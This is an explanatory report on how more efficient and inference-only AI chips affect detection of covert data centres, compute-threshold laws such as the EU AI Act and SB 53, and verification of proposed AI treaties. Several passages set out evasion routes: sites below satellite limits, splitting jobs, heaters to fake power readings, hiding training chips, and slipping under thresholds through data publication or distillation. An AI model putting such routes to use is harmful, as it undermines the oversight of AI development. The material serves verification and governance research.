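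That could change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. At Horinger's efficiency, those chips would need 25 to 38 gigawatts, more than all of China's data centres can supply today.

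## Would lower energy use make AI data centres smaller or harder to find?

More efficient chips would make a covert data centre somewhat harder to find. They probably won't make commercial data centres smaller, because operators mostly use the power they save to run more chips. Outsiders who can't enter a building often have to estimate its computing capacity from its electricity use, so both effects matter for compute governance.

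### What shows from outside

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses leaves it as heat. A large site therefore needs enough cooling equipment to remove that heat, as well as a large grid connection, and analysts can look for both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as the features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images.

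Epoch AI also estimates a data centre's power use from its cooling equipment. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. Most estimates are less precise, and Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once estimated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

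Local records provide some of the missing information. Developers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the permit shows how much power the generators can supply. An electricity company can also see whether a customer's load stays high and steady day and night, as a data centre's usually does.

Heat can show whether a site is running. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes infrared imaging to find concealed data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. SynMax, a company that sells thermal surveys, describes in *From land clearing to thermal signatures* how it flew a thermal camera over a 50-megawatt building with a reported start date of October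 2025. The rooftop coolers were cold, so the building was not yet operating.

These methods reveal much less about what a site computes. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

### How small a site can investigators find?

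Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties worry that a country could break an agreement at undeclared sites while inspectors watch the declared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a site must be to escape each detection method. They put the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s.

| Site's power | H100-equivalents | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
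|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1 megawatt | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 0.1 megawatts | 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt AI site stands out because it gives off a lot of heat for its size. It fits in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 0.1-megawatt data centre fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

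Electricity records become less useful at about the same rate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, though the true number was probably higher even then. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses have loads of that size.

The satellite limit comes from a single test. A publicly available program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the program can find sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also do better than a public program. The conversion to chips is rough too, because it allows only one kilowatt for each H100. Epoch AI generally multiplies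 the chips' rated power by 1.74 to account for servers and networking. If cooling and power conversion add another quarter, an H100 takes about 1.5 kilowatts and a 10-megawatt site holds about 6,600 of them.

Deliberate hiding makes detection harder at any size. An operator can stay out of the utility's records by generating its own electricity, although gas turbines show up in satellite images. It can also put the chips in a very large building, where a cooling tower is normal. Some data centres are hard to assess from outside even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining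 images with suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites, but expect a well-guarded underwater site to escape most detection methods.

Current rules cap computing power at levels that need far less than 10 megawatts. The US cap of 12 million TPP allows 758 H100s, which would draw about 1.2 megawatts, or 224 Jalapeños, which would draw about 0.35 megawatts. Satellites could not be used to enforce that cap, whichever chip the data centre used. The 16 H100s in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would need about 24 kilowatts.

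A treaty could leave out the sites that are too small to find. War on the Rocks compares the problem to the nuclear test-ban negotiations, where governments had to decide how much undetected testing they could tolerate. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed excluded underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections.

### A 100-megawatt job on better chips

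Suppose a job needs a 100-megawatt site with current GPUs. If a new chip does 1.7 times the work per kilowatt, the ratio OpenAI reported for Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1, the same job would need about 59 megawatts. At three times the work per kilowatt, it would need about 33 megawatts.

Those figures assume that the whole site becomes more efficient, but vendors usually measure the ratio at the chip. With the allowances above, the chips in the 100-megawatt site draw about 46 megawatts, the other computing equipment 34, and cooling and power conversion 20. The last column of the table shows the result if the chips improve but the other computing equipment does not.

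| Gain in work per kilowatt | Site needed if everything improves, megawatts | Site needed if only the chips improve, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 59 | 76 |
| 3 times | 33 | 62 |
| 10 times | 10 | 48 |

Most real cases should fall between the two columns, because faster chips need fewer servers around them. SemiAnalysis's figures for complete racks put Jalapeño's lead at only about 1.5 times when running DeepSeek R1, which would mean a 67-megawatt site.

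Every site in the table is at or above the 10-megawatt limit. At about 30 megawatts per cooling tower, as in Omaha, the original site would have three or four towers and the 33-megawatt site would still have one. A threefold efficiency gain would hide a site only if it would otherwise have drawn less than 30 megawatts, and a 1.7-fold gain only if it would have drawn less than 17. Some vendors claim much larger gains, but these would rarely apply because a covert operator trying to save power would run large batches.

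Splitting inference among smaller sites is a better way to hide it than reducing its energy use. An operator could divide a 100-megawatt job among eleven sites of about 9 megawatts each without buying new chips, because each request runs independently. Chips three times as efficient would cut that to four sites. The operator would then need fewer buildings, staff and suppliers, so fewer people might reveal the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar point about small sites, which employ fewer people and attract less public attention.

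Efficiency also weakens several kinds of evidence at once, because a chip that uses less power needs a smaller grid connection and less cooling, and gives off less heat. Koopmanschap and Barten treat electricity records and images as independent checks. That is right when an operator tries to disguise a building, because defeating one check doesn't defeat the other, but not when the chips themselves use less power.

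### Why commercial sites don't shrink

A company that sells tokens has no reason to keep its output fixed. OpenAI's figures for DeepSeek R1, adjusted for the rest of the rack and the building, imply about 0.17 joules per token for a GB300 and 0.115 for Jalapeño. A 100-megawatt site could then process about 590 million tokens per second with GB300s or 870 million with Jalapeño chips. An operator with customers waiting would almost certainly produce the extra 280 million tokens per second rather than cut its power use by a third.

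Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to use more power even as its computing becomes more energy-efficient. *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds, while computing capacity per megawatt would rise 2.7-fold. At that efficiency, Google could provide today's capacity with 87 megawatts.

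A rebound effect occurs when efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, which offsets some or all of the saving. For AI, the usual version of this effect should be weak, because by the earlier estimate for OpenAI, halving the energy per token would lower the cost of a token by only about 2.5 per cent. Customers would have to double their use in response to that price cut to use up the saved electricity.

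Limited power is a stronger reason to expect growth. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that even doubling electricity prices would cost a US facility less than a one-year delay. If so, a company that already has power at a working site has a strong reason to use all of it. Demand also seems to be growing much faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggested in early 2026 that demand was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency would offset less than three months of growth. Some of that growth would happen without better chips, so it isn't all rebound, but it would still use the power that better chips free up.

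Epoch AI estimated that AI chips sold worldwide up to the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents. At Omaha's current efficiency, those chips would need about 24 gigawatts for computing equipment, or 30 with cooling and power conversion, if they all ran at full power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as about a million US homes, so 30 gigawatts would supply roughly 30 million. The 30-gigawatt figure is a rough maximum, since many chips run below full power and some are probably no longer in use.

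Malaysia is Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data-centre market. *Data Centre Electricity Demand In Malaysia Projected To Surge To 31%* puts its data centres' current use at 10,544 gigawatt-hours a year (an average of 1.2 gigawatts), or 7 per cent of the country's electricity. It cites a government ministry's projection that this will reach 73,274 gigawatt-hours (8.4 gigawatts), or 31 per cent, by 2035. Another forecast from the same ministry, reported in The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*, gives data centres only 21 per cent of demand by 2050. The forecasts differ on the size of the increase, but both show demand growing despite any efficiency gains.

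Commercial sites will probably stay easy to find. A covert operator may need a fixed amount of computing, so more efficient chips would cut its power use and there would be less evidence of its site. But it would first have to obtain those chips without leaving a trail in the supply chain.

### One power reading, several amounts of computing

More efficient chips make it harder to estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its power use, because the same power reading can now mean very different amounts of computing. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. The table compares it with Omaha and shows how much computing a 10-megawatt site could hold at each level of efficiency if 8 megawatts went to computing equipment.

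| Chips as installed at | H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment | H100-equivalents in a 10-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 480 | 3,800 |
| Google Omaha, now | 840 | 6,700 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 2,290 | 18,300 |

If satellites keep missing sites below 10 megawatts, the most computing a site can do without satellites detecting it will grow by a factor of 2.7 in about two years at Google's projected efficiency. An operator limited to Huawei's current chips could hide only about a fifth as much as one with Google's future chips.

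When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a data centre contains, it infers the type from the owner and the opening date. It assumes, for example, that a Microsoft data centre operating by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. This method works well if each company buys one main chip at a time. It will work less well as companies such as OpenAI run Nvidia's, AMD's, Google's and their own chips together, because analysts would also have to guess the share of each.

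Power readings can also change when the computing doesn't. In The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026), an official says that data centres took a record 9.3 per cent of Malaysia's power in one week of August, compared with an average of 7 per cent for the year. The official attributes the increase to cooling in hot weather. An inspector who attributed it to new chips would have overestimated the number of chips by up to a third.

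### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's investment, trade and industry minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a planned law would require data centres to disclose both their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. They would also have to disclose their locations, operators and large cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad.

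The plan has since narrowed. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Johari says it will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. The government expects to put a bill before Parliament in 2027.

Both numbers together would be more useful than either alone. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 Nvidia H200s, each rated at 700 watts. With the same allowances as before, the site should draw at most about 15 megawatts. But the same power could run nearly 10,000 Jalapeños, each with more than three times the TPP of an H200. An inspector can therefore infer little about the site's computing capacity from the power reading without knowing which chip it uses.

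A reading well above 15 megawatts would show that the site contains equipment missing from the list. That equipment might be legitimate, because the plan leaves out ordinary servers and uncontrolled chips. A reading well below 15 megawatts is weaker evidence that GPUs are missing from the site. They could be in China, but they could also be waiting for installation or running decode, during which H100s in one test drew about a third of their rated power.

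A smuggler could also fake the reading by replacing the chips with electric heaters. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H200s are worth $300 million, while running 15 megawatts of heaters for a year would cost about $11 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Tom's Hardware calls it "virtually impossible" to determine the number of accelerators from power use alone, and argues that reliable verification needs physical audits or some way to track individual chips. Johari has not said whether the law will require serial numbers or inspections. With serial numbers, an inspector could check a random sample of servers against the import records, and use the power data to decide which sites to visit first.

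Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) quotes Johari's example of a data centre that books 100 megawatts, uses 50 and still pays for the rest. According to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*, approved projects could together draw about 23,500 megawatts. That is nearly three times the average use that the government projects for 2035. The charge would discourage companies from reserving power for data centres that exist mainly on paper. It would also make saving power less worthwhile, since an operator that switched to more efficient chips would keep paying for the freed capacity unless it used that capacity to run more of them.

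## Can chips built only for inference help to build more capable models?

Inference-only chips can help, although other chips have to do part of the work. Developers now run models to improve them, and inference chips can do much of that computation. This complicates laws that use the number of training operations to decide which models to regulate. It also weakens an attractive proposal for a treaty that would let countries keep chips that can run AI models but can't train them.

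### What training needs

Inference passes data through a model in one direction, called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. The training software uses these values, called gradients, to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to calculating training computation, counts about two operations per parameter for a forward pass and twice as many for a backward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass alone.

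Memory is a bigger obstacle. The table shows what a 70-billion-parameter model occupies under a common training recipe.

| Stored in memory | Inference, gigabytes | Training, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 (8 bits each) | 280 (32 bits each) |
| Gradients | 0 | 140 (16 bits each) |
| Running averages of past gradients | 0 | 560 (two per parameter, 32 bits each) |
| Total | 70 | 980 |

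The parameters need 32 bits because each adjustment may be a tiny fraction of a parameter's value, and rounding to 8 bits would often erase it. The multiplications themselves can use 16 bits or fewer. Training also has to keep activations, the intermediate results of each layer, until the backward pass uses them. Developers can discard some and recalculate them later, which saves memory but takes more arithmetic.

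Training also needs faster links between chips than inference does. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, large-scale training connects thousands of chips at high bandwidth, while dozens to the low hundreds are enough for efficient inference. For example, if each group of chips has to combine 140 gigabytes of gradients with the other groups' at every step, and a step takes ten seconds, that is 14 gigabytes per second. A group that generates 100,000 tokens per second for users sends out about 0.4 megabytes per second, about 35,000 times less.

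These needs affect the rival chips very differently.

| Chip | Can it train? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | No | The factory fixes the parameters |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | No, according to its maker | Designed only for inference |
| Groq 3 LPU | Very badly | The example needs 1,960 chips, against 140 for inference |
| Nvidia H20 | Yes, slowly | 15 per cent of the H100's peak arithmetic |
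| Google TPU 8i | Yes, for post-training | Google makes a separate chip for large training runs |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Yes | Large models need memory outside the wafer |

TNW's *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* lists the chip's inability to train among OpenAI's own caveats. But because the chip is programmable, it can probably train to some degree. The backward pass, like inference, consists mostly of matrix multiplication, and five Jalapeños have enough memory for the 980 gigabytes in the example. A determined owner might get a small model to train on them, slowly. The HC1's parameters are built into the chip, so programming can't change them.

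### Running a model in order to train it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, software or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. Generating the attempts is inference, so only the parameter update needs a chip that can train.

The split between generation and training depends on how many attempts the developer generates for each one used in an update. Each generated token takes one forward pass, and each token used in training takes the equivalent of three forward passes. Generation also takes longer per operation, because memory limits its speed. The last column of the table assumes that chips reach 10 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed when generating and 40 per cent when training. Both percentages are invented but plausible, and the table leaves out the work of reading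 the problems and scoring the attempts.

| Attempts generated per attempt used | Generation's share of arithmetic, per cent | Generation's share of chip time, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 57 |
| 4 | 57 | 84 |
| 10 | 77 | 93 |

Developers rarely publish how much computing reinforcement learning takes. One of the few public figures is for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the first and normally largest stage of training. He puts the model's post-training at about 10²⁶ operations and thinks it brought little improvement. That figure is second-hand and more than a year old, and it doesn't separate the computing used to generate the model's attempts at tasks from the computing used to update the model.

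Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 computing went to inference and the rest to research and training. This understates inference because the estimate includes only the inference OpenAI ran for users, and research and training also involved a good deal of generation.

Models also write training data. Ord describes a developer who has a model reason at length to write proofs and programs, tests them, and adds the best ones to the next model's training data. This works best where software can check the answer. A developer could also have a model remove the poor parts of existing text. Ord cites an estimate that the internet holds about 30 times as much text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, so he thinks developers are short of good text, not text in general.

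A related method, distillation, trains one model to copy another's outputs, and usually produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A developer can repeat it in a loop, letting a model think for longer, training a successor to give the same answers quickly, and then letting the successor think for longer. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, choosing each move with a search that ran its network thousands of times, and then trained the network to predict those choices. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had a rating of 5,185 with the search, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without the search, the final network still had a rating of 3,055, which is professional strength.

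Nearly all the work in that loop is inference. It is uncertain whether the loop would work as well for language models, partly because success is harder to judge in an essay than in a game of Go, which has a clear winner. Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had been seen to succeed with the method. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds that the conditions for it are improving. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of ability has fallen about 73-fold a year, though estimates range from 27-fold to 32,000-fold depending on how they are made.

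### Running a finished model for longer

A model often gives better answers, without further training, if it writes more intermediate reasoning. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that using ten times as much compute for inference on a task can improve performance by the same amount as using 3 to 10 times as much for pre-training, until the gains level off. More efficient chips make this improvement cheaper.

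A developer can also run many copies of a model at once. Ord quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model could later run "millions" of copies. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing to think well, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many. Copies can do research, including on hardware. OpenAI (2026) says its models sped up parts of the design of Jalapeño, which went from first design to manufacture in nine months.

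The simplest way inference chips can help is by freeing GPUs for training, which requires no new training method. Suppose a company has a 100-megawatt site that can't get more power, and uses half of it to serve customers and half to train. If it moves the customers to chips that do 1.5 times the work per kilowatt, serving them takes about 33 megawatts instead of 50. The other 17 can power more GPUs, which increases the company's training capacity by a third.

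### Which operations the law counts

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

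Both thresholds count more than the first training run. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to include, as a general rule, all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, and gives examples of what to leave out. SB 53 includes the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

| Use of computing | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
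|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Probably counted, under the general rule | Probably counted, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model that a smaller one copies | Not counted | Not mentioned |
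| Tests of the finished model | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users, however long the model reasons | Not counted | Not counted |

Under the EU guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Most inference during training therefore seems to count towards the threshold. Exploratory research doesn't count if it helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". It is unclear how that wording applies when AI agents run the experiments and pass on the lessons.

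A developer could get below the EU threshold by publishing the data it generates, because the compute used to generate public data isn't counted. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁴ to generate private data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. If the developer published the data, the total would fall to 9 × 10²⁴, and the model would be the same. Competitors could then use the data too, which may deter most companies.

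Distillation leaves a wider gap, because a company could train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and sell a smaller model trained on its answers. Of the larger model's computation, only the part used to generate those answers would count towards the smaller model's total. Ord points out that the EU's oversight begins when a company puts a model on the market. The Commission could still designate the smaller model because of its capabilities. SB 53 would cover the larger model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law applies to developers from the start of such a run, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

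Using more efficient chips to generate training data doesn't reduce the compute counted toward the EU threshold. The EU guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its length in bits, so generating data at 4 bits instead of 16 leaves the total unchanged. Export rules, by contrast, would give a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. A developer with more efficient chips reaches the same EU threshold using less electricity. A 70-billion-parameter model would have to generate about 70 trillion tokens before generation alone reached 10²⁵ operations.

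Ordinary training is pushing more models over the EU's regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated, but the Commission hadn't committed to it. Raising it would exempt some harmless models, but also more models that become dangerous only when someone runs them at length.

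### Does longer reasoning undermine the thresholds?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord argued that rapid growth in inference after release could "derail" governance based on training-compute thresholds. By October he had softened this to "potentially undermine". In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds, uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷, which is above both.

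Defenders of thresholds see them as a first filter, not a precise measure of danger. In a 2024 paper that Ord cites, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training computation should pick out models for closer examination but shouldn't by itself decide what precautions a developer takes. On that view, a threshold is still useful if it misses some models, as long as most of the models that need examining exceed it. Ord partly agrees. He expects the most capable models will still be those with a lot of training, since these also benefit from longer reasoning.

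Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument with published benchmark scores. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so he had some reason to want such thresholds to work. Models trained with more computation scored higher at every inference budget, and in every period the gains from further reasoning eventually ran out. He estimates that a model with a tenth of the training computation needs about 25 times as many tokens to match the larger one. However, the token counts he gives for one science test, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only about 14.

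Either ratio is compatible with Ord's example. To make up for a thousandfold difference in training, a model would need between 3,000 and 16,000 times as many tokens, a range that includes Ord's 10,000. The disagreement is about whether a small model keeps improving for that many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that it usually doesn't, though the number of tokens at which scores peak has been rising on most tests. His data also cover only single attempts, not the common method of generating many answers and picking the best.

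At an exchange rate of 25 times as many tokens for ten times the training computation, a chip that produces 1.5 times as many tokens from the same power is roughly equivalent to 1.3 times the training computation. That gain is too small to undermine a threshold. A tenfold gain in tokens would be equivalent to about five times the training computation.

Reinforcement learning and distillation are harder to dismiss, because they raise the level at which a model's performance plateaus. Ruiloba Portilla thinks they may be the more serious worry for training thresholds. Ord notes that the EU threshold counts inference during training, but warns that companies could use such inference to improve their models substantially without outsiders knowing. Regulators also have to rely on developers to report the operations. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models that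 developers have prepared for long reasoning, and testing capabilities directly with a generous inference budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference into account.

### Hardware that can run models but not train them

A treaty that stopped the development of more powerful AI would be easier to accept if people could keep using the AI they have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft of such a treaty, would let existing services such as ChatGPT continue under supervision, and presents this as a reason for countries to join. It would limit the bandwidth between chips so that they could serve users but not train models together, and would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify.

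*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that limits on the links between servers are feasible in under a year. It also proposes chips that run only code approved by an international authority, such as the code for one particular model on one type of server, but these would need new hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes similar tools, including "model locking" and fixed sets of chips that can't join a larger cluster.

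These plans would restrict general-purpose chips, mostly through firmware or secure add-on circuits, which someone might break. A chip designed without the means to train doesn't need these restrictions, and one like the HC1 can run only the model built into it. A government could allow such chips to be sold widely and focus its inspectors on the rest.

The strongest objection is that inference chips can take over most of a forbidden training project. If a reinforcement-learning run needs 10,000 H100s and generates ten attempts for each one it uses, generation takes 93 per cent of the chip time on the invented figures above. A country could do that part openly on permitted chips and hide only about 700 H100s for the updates. The hidden chips would draw roughly one megawatt, about as much as a large hotel and far less than satellites can reliably detect. Bandwidth limits wouldn't stop the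 project, because the hidden chips would receive only tokens and send back a 70-gigabyte copy of the updated 70-billion-parameter model.

An effective treaty would therefore have to control which parameters a chip can load, as well as whether it can train. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the parameters, so a chip locked to an approved model couldn't generate attempts for the next version. It could still generate synthetic data for training a different model. That would help a country catch up with the approved model, and perhaps surpass it in subjects where software can check the answers.

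A limit on links between chips that is strict enough to block the exchange of gradients could also slow down services for agents, which move conversations' caches, often gigabytes each, between machines. Researchers are developing ways to train over slow links, and *Article VIII* of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would restrict that research. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher who proposes such a treaty acknowledges that it is hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

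Most of the AI computing power sold so far can train models. In *Part III*, a study of chips with built-in guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) conclude that a treaty would also have to register and manage stocks of ordinary chips. They add that tampering with even a few chips could be enough for forbidden fine-tuning. The problem of existing chips would shrink with time, since AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *Article VI* from If Anyone Builds It.

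Fixed-model chips are also expensive to keep up to date. An operator who replaces its chips every year to get the latest model, instead of every four years, buys four times as many. With Liu and colleagues' cheaper design, each new version of a 120-billion-parameter model would add an estimated $44 million in costs before any chips were made. Few companies would accept these costs while their competitors' models improved every few months. A treaty that froze development would remove most of the cost, because the approved model would stay current while the treaty lasted.

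Mistakes would still be a problem. If testers found that an approved model could help someone build a biological weapon, the chips' owners would have to scrap them or correct the model in place. The HC1 can store small sets of fine-tuning adjustments, which might be enough to correct the model. But an owner could use the same feature to remove the model's safety training.
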